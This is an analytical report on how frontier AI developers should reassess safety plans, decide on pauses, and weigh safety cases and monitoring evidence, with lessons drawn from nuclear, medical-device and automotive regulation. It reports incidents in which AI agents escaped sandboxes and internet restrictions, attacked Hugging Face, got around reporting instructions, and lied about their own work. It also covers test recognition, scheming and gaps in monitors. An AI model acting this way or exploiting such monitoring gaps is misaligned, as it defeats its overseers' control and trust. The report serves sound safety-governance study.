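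The Code partly deals with this by requiring signatories' yearly assessment to consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. They should therefore ask whether the plan would work for agents that can handle tasks eight times as long. The Code also adds quicker tests between full assessments, at "trigger points" that signatories choose and must describe and justify in the plan. These points can depend on time, the amount of computation used in training, the stage of development, who has access, or what tools the model has.

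### Events as triggers

Under the Code, signatories must reassess their plan early if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it. One example is a serious incident or near miss involving "similar models", so an accident at one company can oblige its competitors to reassess their own plans. Another is a material change in how a company develops its models.

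A safety plan should have separate triggers for changes in a model's surroundings, because these can create a hazard even if nobody retrains the model. The same model is more dangerous with a web browser, a bank account or a thousand copies of itself. A developer can define these triggers as plain conditions, such as reassessing whenever more than 100 agents can write to the same service. The number is invented and the example relies on hindsight, but this trigger would have applied to OpenAI's tests well before the attack on Hugging Face.

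An incident works as a trigger only if somebody notices it and has the authority to declare it. If only senior managers can declare one, a warning that never reaches them has no effect, as happened with the agents' message board. It is safer to let any on-call employee start the process and require a senior manager to give written reasons for cancelling it. This will produce some false alarms. If most of them lead to long stoppages, staff will start ignoring the process, so the first step should be quick.

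### Measures that need no named hazard

A developer can also tie reviews to a general measure of how capable its models are, without naming specific abilities. Training compute is the most convenient measure because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can schedule an assessment before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such criteria may quickly become outdated. Abilities and risks increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, neither of which counts towards training compute. Developers also learn to train better models with the same amount of compute.

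Capability indices, such as the one published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combine results from many tests into one score. They can reflect improvements that training compute does not. But a developer can calculate the score only once it has a model to test, and an ability that none of the tests measures may not affect the score.

OpenAI has proposed a third measure, called perplexity. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity shows how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

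log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexity scores for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today.

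A general trigger would help in that situation, since it could show when a developer should search harder without specifying what to look for. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The company considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for those thresholds. It wants the conditions for passing the first one to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can still follow what a model is doing.

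The proposal does not yet pass the content test because it sets no score at which anyone would have to stop. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI could fix this by setting a score and naming the evidence it would need to go further. Pachocki's post already gives one example of such evidence, a successor to the current method of monitoring models through their chains of thought.

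Perplexity also has a serious weakness as a trigger. It measures the result of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which made them far more capable. OpenAI concedes that reasoning does not lower a model's score, so a trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

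The scores are also hard to compare. They depend on which text a developer uses and how it divides that text into tokens. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders do not have. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the problem of comparison, while researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. A company can still use its own scores to schedule its reviews, as long as it keeps the text and the tokens the same.

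Equal drops in the score would not be equally safe. Part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and OpenAI expects small improvements near the unknown lower limit to correspond to large gains in ability. A developer that reviewed its plan after every drop of 0.05 would therefore face larger unexpected gains in ability each time.

Since these measures fail in different ways, a developer does better to use several and reassess as soon as any one of them reaches its trigger. This will produce more false alarms than a single measure would. The extra alarms are manageable if the response begins with a short assessment, but much less so if every alarm stops a training run.

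### Continue, restrict or pause

While a developer investigates something new, it can continue as before, restrict what the model can do and who can use it, or pause until the assessment is finished. Continuing makes sense when any harm would be slow and reversible and somebody is watching for it. Restricting might mean keeping the model off the internet or limiting it to a few users. This lets researchers keep studying the model, but safeguards take resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Pausing gives the most protection but disrupts the developer's work the most.

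A plan should settle in advance whether to pause when a new capability appears. Suppose a week's pause costs $20 million and might prevent $2 billion in harm. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that harm during the week is above 1 percent. For a capability discovered yesterday, nobody can say whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so managers can find an estimate to support whichever choice they prefer.

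OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of a cautious default, in which precautions apply while a capability is still only suspected. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements, let the rest continue, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

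The company treated uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards for Astra. In February, however, it had left the disputed misalignment safeguards off for GPT-5.3-Codex because that model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. A reviewer can check whether each condition requires safeguards when a model "has shown" a capability or when the company "cannot rule out" that capability, since the two wordings lead to opposite results when tests are inconclusive.

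### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026. A reviewer needs to know whether a written rule required each decision or managers made it at their own discretion, because only a rule gives outsiders reason to expect the same decision next time.

| Decision | What prompted it | What stopped | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Work below the new security standard | Mostly a written rule |
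| OpenAI pauses training, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest run for longer | Apparently discretion |
| OpenAI pauses again, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Apparently discretion |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | The release | Apparently discretion |
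| Anthropic delays its next model, November | No specific incident | The start of pretraining, for at least six weeks | Discretion |

The first decision has the clearest basis in a written rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Managers first had to decide that unresolved doubt was enough to apply the rule.

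The August pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, went further than the framework appears to have required. OpenAI said it wanted time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The rule on unresolved alerts covers the activity that caused an alert, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation across its most capable models. An internal rule may have required this, but no published OpenAI rule clearly does.

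In a separate case, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Chief executive Sam Altman called the decision "normal course", since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base.

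It is encouraging that managers in these cases stopped work when no published rule clearly required it, and that they could respond to events nobody had written a rule for. But managers under more pressure might decide differently. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether other developers work to comparable standards.

After a discretionary pause, it is useful to ask whether the plan would now require one if the same event happened again. OpenAI has partly moved from discretionary to required pauses. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

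The 35 seconds matter less when people have to make the decision. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to judge the most serious alerts. Nearly an hour could pass before anyone gives the order, so the automatic stop is the more valuable protection.

Anthropic's delay raises the question of how a pause ends. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion piece, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It does accept that there was some delay, because the company disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal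 risk.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This passes the content test because the end of a training run is a describable event and the company must then give up something useful. But Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, which it still allows. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

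### When the author rewrites the promise

Anthropic had made a much stronger commitment in its first safety policy, published in 2023. It promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. The company removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer commit to pausing without a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It said the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. It added that a single company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards without cooperation from others.

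This argument has some merit. If rivals are close behind and less careful, one company's pause may delay the danger by only a few weeks. Withdrawing a promise the company doesn't expect to keep is also more honest than breaking it. But nearly every developer can say that its competitors are worse, and if all of them reason this way, none will pause. The old promise was also meant for the moment when stopping would be expensive, so it gives little protection if the company withdraws it as that moment approaches.

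The new version is weaker by the content test. The old one obliged Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The new one obliges it to stop only if it also has a significant lead, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does. The delay in November shows that Anthropic is still willing to slow down alone, at least when it is ahead. In late September, thezvi had judged that Anthropic had a clear lead.

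A reviewer therefore has to treat the rules for changing a plan as part of every commitment in it. California requires developers to publish a material change and their justification within 30 days of making the change. Signatories of the EU Code keep a log of changes and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Under both rules, outsiders learn about a change, but a developer can still loosen a threshold just before a model crosses it. A stronger plan would let the developer tighten its rules immediately but make it wait, for example, 60 days before loosening them, and would keep the old rules for any model already in training.

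### How nuclear plants screen changes

Nuclear power plants face a similar problem, because their operators constantly change equipment and procedures and the regulator cannot approve every change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles this with a rule called 10 CFR 50.59. Each American plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. Engineers first screen a proposed change to see whether it could affect a safety function described in the report. If it could, they answer eight questions about it.

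Several of the questions are about whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already in the report. Another is whether it could create the possibility of an accident "of a different type" from any previously evaluated. If the answer to any question is yes, the operator needs the commission's approval before making the change. The operator must also keep a written evaluation explaining its answers.

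The question about new types of accident is a good model for AI plans because it holds up a change even if nobody knows how likely the accident is. Suppose a developer wants to let agents in separate tests write to a shared service, but its existing risk assessment considers only agents working alone. Agents acting together could cause a type of accident the assessment does not cover, so the developer would need approval first.

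The comparison has limits, because an accident can only be called "different" if there is a list of known accidents to compare it with. A nuclear plant has a long list of analysed accidents, but nobody has a comparable account of what a frontier model can do. If a list for AI models is very detailed, every new model will seem to create a new type of accident, but if it contains only broad headings such as loss of control, almost no new model will.

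The operator also answers the questions itself and can get them wrong. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant after concluding that the design changes did not need full prior approval under the rule. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found that tubes had been wearing against one another, which the designers had not expected. The company closed both reactors permanently in 2013. The inspector general later found that the commission's staff had missed chances to notice weaknesses in the company's evaluation.

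### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different method for medical devices, including those that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

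The manufacturer of a program that looks for tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new types of scanner, and to release each update only if the program still finds at least 95 percent of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. If an update finds 93 percent, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer also cannot use the plan to start selling the program for a different disease.

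An AI developer could use the same method for routine changes. It might get advance approval to retrain a model with the same tools and limited extra computing power, provided the results of agreed tests stay within set limits. Reviewers would then have more time for changes that nobody planned.

The method works less well for frontier models themselves. A lung-scan program has one intended use, so a fixed test covers most of what matters. A retrained frontier model could stay within every agreed limit and still gain an ability that none of the tests measures. Advance approval should therefore lapse if staff observe a new kind of behaviour, even if all test results are acceptable. The nuclear question about accidents of a different type could serve as that condition.

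### Whether required planning works

Governments required companies to plan for risks long before AI safety plans existed. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer used examples from food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals to study laws that require companies to analyse their own risks and write plans to control them. They argued that this approach suits industries in which companies differ too much for one detailed rule and regulators cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions fit frontier AI. However, their argument rests on theory and case studies, and they warned that companies may treat planning as a formality unless regulators check the plans and how companies carry them out.

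In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Most of the laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, about 31,000 in all. Factories that had to plan reduced their reported releases by nearly 30 percent more than the others.

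This is a surprisingly large effect for a duty to write a plan, but there are reasons for caution. Factories reported their own releases, and the study added up pounds of chemicals regardless of toxicity. Factories also stopped reporting a chemical once they used less than a set amount, so a small cut in use could look like an end to releases. Bennear later estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from other states in ways the comparison did not capture.

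The factories also had a much easier problem. They were planning for known chemicals that they could weigh, and using less of them often saved money, whereas an AI developer has to plan for abilities it may not recognise, and pausing costs it money. The study is good evidence that making managers examine a known problem can lead them to reduce it, but it provides almost no evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

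Bennear also found that the effect faded after about six years. Factories may have had few cheap improvements left by then, or planning may have become routine paperwork. A reviewer can check for the second possibility by comparing several years of a developer's reviews to see what each one changed. If three reviews in a row changed no safeguard, threshold or test while models became many times more capable, the developer is probably doing the reviews only to meet the deadline.

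## Weighing evidence when there is no agreed test

A pause or restriction gives a developer time to find out whether a new ability is dangerous. The developer would normally run an evaluation, but nobody has one ready for an ability that staff have only just noticed. The developer still has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the reviewer has to judge the evidence it offers in place of a test result.

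### What an evaluation needs

To test for a hazard, evaluators need a description of it, a pass mark, and a model that behaves in the test as it does in use. Any of these may be missing when an ability is new.

Evaluators base their tasks on descriptions of a model's behaviour, so they tend to miss behaviour that nobody has described. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had instructions to report some results only on the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on required results on a public site. Earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on the public site. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such failures. The company paused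 access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and later restored limited use. It concluded that no "fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

A new test also lacks a meaningful pass mark. If a model gets around its restrictions in 12 tasks out of 100, nobody yet knows whether that score is dangerous. For biological weapons, evaluators can at least compare a model with experts and beginners and argue about how much help a given score represents. They have no such comparison for a newly noticed ability, so the first pass mark will be largely a guess.

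Even a good capability test can show only whether a model has an ability, not whether a model with that ability is safe to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its research on safety cases, it said that capability evaluations were enough because existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Once a model has such an ability, the developer needs evidence about the safeguards or about how the model behaves.

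### Models that recognise tests

Evidence about a model's behaviour is less reliable if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

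Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of a test, so some of the drop may have occurred because o3 recognised the tests.

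Those experiments used models that are now old, but the problem remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In its September guidelines, OpenAI said developers should track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds" for this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

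Some invented numbers show how misleading a test can be. A model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but in only 0.2 percent of tasks that it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. The evaluators will measure

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%,

which is less than a third of the true rate. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised tests, but they usually learn of it only when the model mentions it in its written reasoning. A model may recognise a test without writing so.

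The worst case is scheming, in which a model hides its abilities and aims while pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) treats this as one reason a system may be unsafe to deploy. A scheming model could do badly on a test on purpose, so a low score would not show that it lacked the ability being tested.

Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly because they expected an automated scorer. A reviewer should therefore take bad results at face value and discount good results, with a larger discount when the test looks artificial.

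### The parts of a safety case

A developer can offer a safety case in place of a test result: a claim, an argument for the claim and the evidence supporting that argument. A good safety case also lists its defeaters, the conditions under which the argument would fail.

A safety case has to make a narrow claim. Anthropic uses AISI's definition, which requires an argument that a system is safe for "a given application in a given environment", so a case for letting 200 employees use a model does not justify a public release. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments and says a full case could easily be hundreds of pages long. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and that developers should aim for a clear argument others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

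Developers can also write a safety case for training a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts designing, training and fine-tuning as development, and argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This has since become more important because, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns, risks now emerge earlier, during development.

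Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the possible arguments into four categories:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- control measures would prevent one;
- the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one;
- credible AI advisers judge the model safe.

Most of these arguments are hard to make for an untested ability. An argument from inability requires a test that has not been agreed, and an argument from trustworthiness depends on the AI behaving in use as it does in tests. Before relying on AI advisers, someone has to show that they are credible. This leaves control measures as the most practical basis for a case written in a hurry.

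### A short case for an untested ability

In this invented example, staff notice that a coding model can predict which parts of its work a person will check. Nobody has a test for this ability. The developer wants 200 programmers to keep using the model for 30 days while researchers build one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For 30 days, 200 programmers can use this version of the model on a closed network without severe harm |
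| Argument | To cause severe harm, the model would have to affect something outside the network before anyone stopped it. The network has no outside connection, and staff would notice misbehaviour quickly |
| Evidence | A team spent two weeks trying to get out of the network and failed. The monitor caught all 60 examples of misbehaviour that testers planted. In five unannounced drills, staff stopped the model within two minutes |
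| Defeaters | The model receives a new tool or more training; an agent gets out; staff miss an alert; the model's code leaves the network |

The evidence looks good, but the case fails because the plan itself includes the last defeater. The argument only addresses a break-out, and it overlooks the code that will leave the network with approval. The programmers are writing that code for the company's products. Somebody will check only parts of it before it leaves, and the model can tell which parts get checked.

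The developer can repair the case by keeping the model's code out of products for 30 days or by having people check every line. A reviewer would also want to know whether the 60 planted examples included misbehaviour in places the model predicted nobody would read.

When a defeater occurs, the permission should end until someone has repaired the argument. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI's July test had no such rule. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his criticism that OpenAI relied on an assessment it made at the start of the test. Alabi argues that each change during a long task should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

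### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

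The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how a company makes decisions, and investigations of misbehaviour. The Indian Express reports that they include checking training data, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so the model does not learn to disguise that reasoning. thezvi adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each approve a run, and that staff would write dissents explaining in advance how the run might go wrong.

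Dissents may be the most useful part of a review when an ability is untested. An engineer can explain how a run might fail even without a test for that failure. The approvers then have to answer the objection or knowingly accept the risk.

A reviewer should check the scope, because the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. The July attack took place during an evaluation, which is not deployment and does not have to be part of a training run. However, SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's monitoring rules are mandatory for both reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, if the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol tier. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

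In August, OpenAI also used smaller runs as evidence about a larger one. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it carried out smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. This is a sensible way to find problems with less compute, but it gives little protection against an ability that appears only at the larger scale.

thezvi considers the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of the blogger's worries is the "enumeration pattern". A developer that has completed every item may treat this as proof of safety, even though nobody has argued that the items together are enough. thezvi would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. That would help with new abilities, because a blocked attempt can reveal a new behaviour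 before it does any damage.

### Cases written to persuade

Critics of safety cases worry more generally that the people who write them want a particular answer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases explain how to write them and hardly any examine whether they work.

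The best-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had been completed recently, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that it was full of errors and had missed the most serious dangers. The people who worked on the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model that employees have used for months without trouble.

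Specialists in safety engineering have also criticised safety cases for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the limits of current ones by the standards of the industries that developed the method, and reworks an example.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a company without one would make the same decision with the same bias and leave less for anyone to criticise. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind authors what they were looking for, and making them shorter and easier to understand. A developer can also pay a second team to write the case against going ahead, with the same access to the model and no bonus that depends on the release date. It can specify the defeaters, meaning the findings that would undermine the safety case, before the results come in, so that managers cannot explain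 them away afterwards.

These replies are a good defence of having safety cases, but they do not show that any particular case is trustworthy. The developer still chooses which evidence to include. A reviewer can ask for a list of every test the developer ran on the model, including those the case does not mention, and read the omitted results first.

### Safeguards that work without naming the hazard

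The safety case for the coding model relied on a closed network, monitoring and the ability to stop the model. These safeguards can be put in place without knowing what the model might do, but each depends on an assumption about how harm happens. Isolation helps only if the model has to get something outside the network to cause harm, and monitoring helps only if misbehaviour leaves traces that a reviewer would find suspicious. A very persuasive model could influence thousands of users through ordinary conversations without breaching its isolation or producing a suspicious message.

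Testers can check whether these safeguards do what they are meant to do. To test isolation, they tell an attacking team to get out by any means. OpenAI has its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. A failure of isolation would matter whatever a real model's reason for trying to escape. To test whether a model can be stopped, someone gives the order without warning, preferably at night, and measures how long the model keeps running.

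Monitoring is harder to test because its builders tend to test it on the misbehaviour they built it to catch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming among its methods. For new hazards, people outside the monitoring team should invent the simulated attacks and keep some secret until the final test.

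A random check can also find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's first layer of monitoring screens a model's internal activity, and the company sends a random 5 percent of the activity that passes this screen to a closer review. Frontier training runs and internal coding agents go straight to the closer review.

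If the screen misses *n* separate cases of misbehaviour, the chance that the random sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95^*n*. This is 5 percent for a single case, and it passes 50 percent at 14 cases and 95 percent at 59. The sample is therefore much more likely to miss a rare act than repeated misbehaviour, though the rare act could be more serious. Even when the sample includes a case, the later reviewer still has to recognise it as misbehaviour.

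Developers often combine safeguards. If monitoring misses 10 percent of escape attempts, isolation fails against 5 percent, and the failures are independent, both fail in only 0.5 percent of attempts. But a capable model might defeat both by, for example, gaining control of a computer they both depend on. Testers should therefore attack the whole system as well as each part.

These results also go out of date. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a monitor that works on a current model may fail on a later one.

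### Replaying the July attack

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

This test is worthwhile because a monitor that missed even a known attack would be useless. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve the system, and the attack was only one case. Even if OpenAI had picked the attack at random and never studied it, a monitor that catches only 5 percent of attacks would have had a one-in-twenty chance of catching it. If a developer replayed 20 randomly chosen, unfamiliar incidents and the monitor caught all of them, the developer could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the monitor catches at least about 86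 percent of such incidents.

Testing a monitor on recordings doesn't show whether real agents would notice it and change what they do. A developer can run the model again in a reconstruction of the original setting, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But it cautioned that the model might not repeat its original actions, because of randomness and flaws in the reconstruction. If nothing goes wrong in a rerun, the developer can't be sure whether the safeguards worked or the model never tried to misbehave.

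The developer doesn't learn from either kind of replay whether people would act on an alert. The response to a real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But by then OpenAI was watching specifically for models reaching the internet.

Later testing gave more reason for caution. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators found gaps in the system, and that METR wants it to withstand "deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" by OpenAI's own agents.

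### What a count of zero can show

A developer can also count how often something goes wrong. If 1,000 independent runs produce no unauthorised access, the developer can calculate an upper limit on the true rate. With a chance *p* of unauthorised access in each run, the probability of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003, so the upper limit at the 95 percent confidence level is about 3 in 1,000. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

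The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rate of 3 in 1,000 would produce about 300 events in 100,000 runs. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 runs without an event.

Missed events and linked runs both raise the upper limit on the rate of unauthorised access. If a monitor detects only 60 percent of unauthorised access, the upper limit after 1,000 apparently clean runs is about 5 in 1,000, or 500 events in 100,000 runs. If the agents work in 20 groups of 50, and the runs in each group succeed or fail together, the developer has only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 14 percent per group. In July, agents shared information and joined a common attack, so treating each agent as independent would have been badly wrong.

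The method needs events that people can recognise and count, and it suits general ones such as unauthorised access, a message between agents that should be isolated, or an attempt to alter a record. Counting these events can give some evidence even about a hazard nobody has described, as long as the hazard produces one of them along the way. Harmful persuasion is much harder to count, because evaluators may disagree about whether a conversation was harmful.

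The count measures frequency, not severity, so a limit of 3 in 1,000 may be acceptable for minor breaches of access and far too high for an attack on a hospital. It also applies only to the model, tools and kinds of task used in the runs. After further training, the developer has to start the count again or give a good reason why the change does not matter. An unexpected new ability would undermine most such reasons.

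### How carmakers handle unknown situations

Automated cars can also fail in situations that nobody has described. A car with no broken parts may crash because low sun blinds its camera or its software does not recognise a person carrying a mattress. The international standard ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

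Under the standard, engineers ask whether they already know a situation and whether it is hazardous. For known hazardous situations, they improve the design or restrict where the car can drive, then test the result. They cannot write a specific test for an unknown hazardous situation, so they set a target for how much varied driving the car must complete without dangerous behaviour. They look for unknown hazards using road trials, randomised simulations and searches for unusual combinations of conditions. When the car does something dangerous in an unfamiliar situation, they add that situation to the known ones and address it. They release the car once they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and keep watching for new situations while it is on the road.

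These targets can be enormous. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. This is the zero-event calculation again, 3 divided by a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, so carmakers have to combine road trials with other evidence.

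AI developers can copy the overall approach by setting aside effort for unknown situations, choosing a target before seeing the results, and turning each surprise into a test. OpenAI did the last of these with its long-running model.

Much of the rest does not carry over to a general-purpose model. A carmaker can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which its car may drive itself. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, established risk management begins by defining a system's purpose, boundaries and likely users, but a general-purpose model has no comparable limits. Most severe harms from driving come from crashes, and investigators can count a self-driving car's crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. AI developers have no similar measure that covers both cyberattacks and manipulation.

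A model might also behave differently during a test, which fog does not do. Further training can give a model an ability unrelated to the one its developer was trying to improve, such as writing computer viruses, whereas a software update may make a car drive worse but will not normally give it an unrelated ability. The standard's methods are therefore most useful where a developer has narrowed the model's use, as with a coding agent on a closed network.

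### Which evidence suits which surprise

The table ranks these kinds of evidence from most to least helpful for hazards nobody has described. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured how well each kind works for new AI capabilities.

| Evidence | Listed hazard arrives early | Setting the plan does not cover | Unlisted hazard | Undescribed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of hazard-independent safeguards | Strong, if the safeguards are ready in time | Strong, if testers include that setting | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
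| Event counts from limited, monitored use | Moderate | Only for the setting observed | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Varied testing, as in ISO 21448 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Replays of past incidents | Weak | Strong for the incident's own setting | Weak | Very weak |
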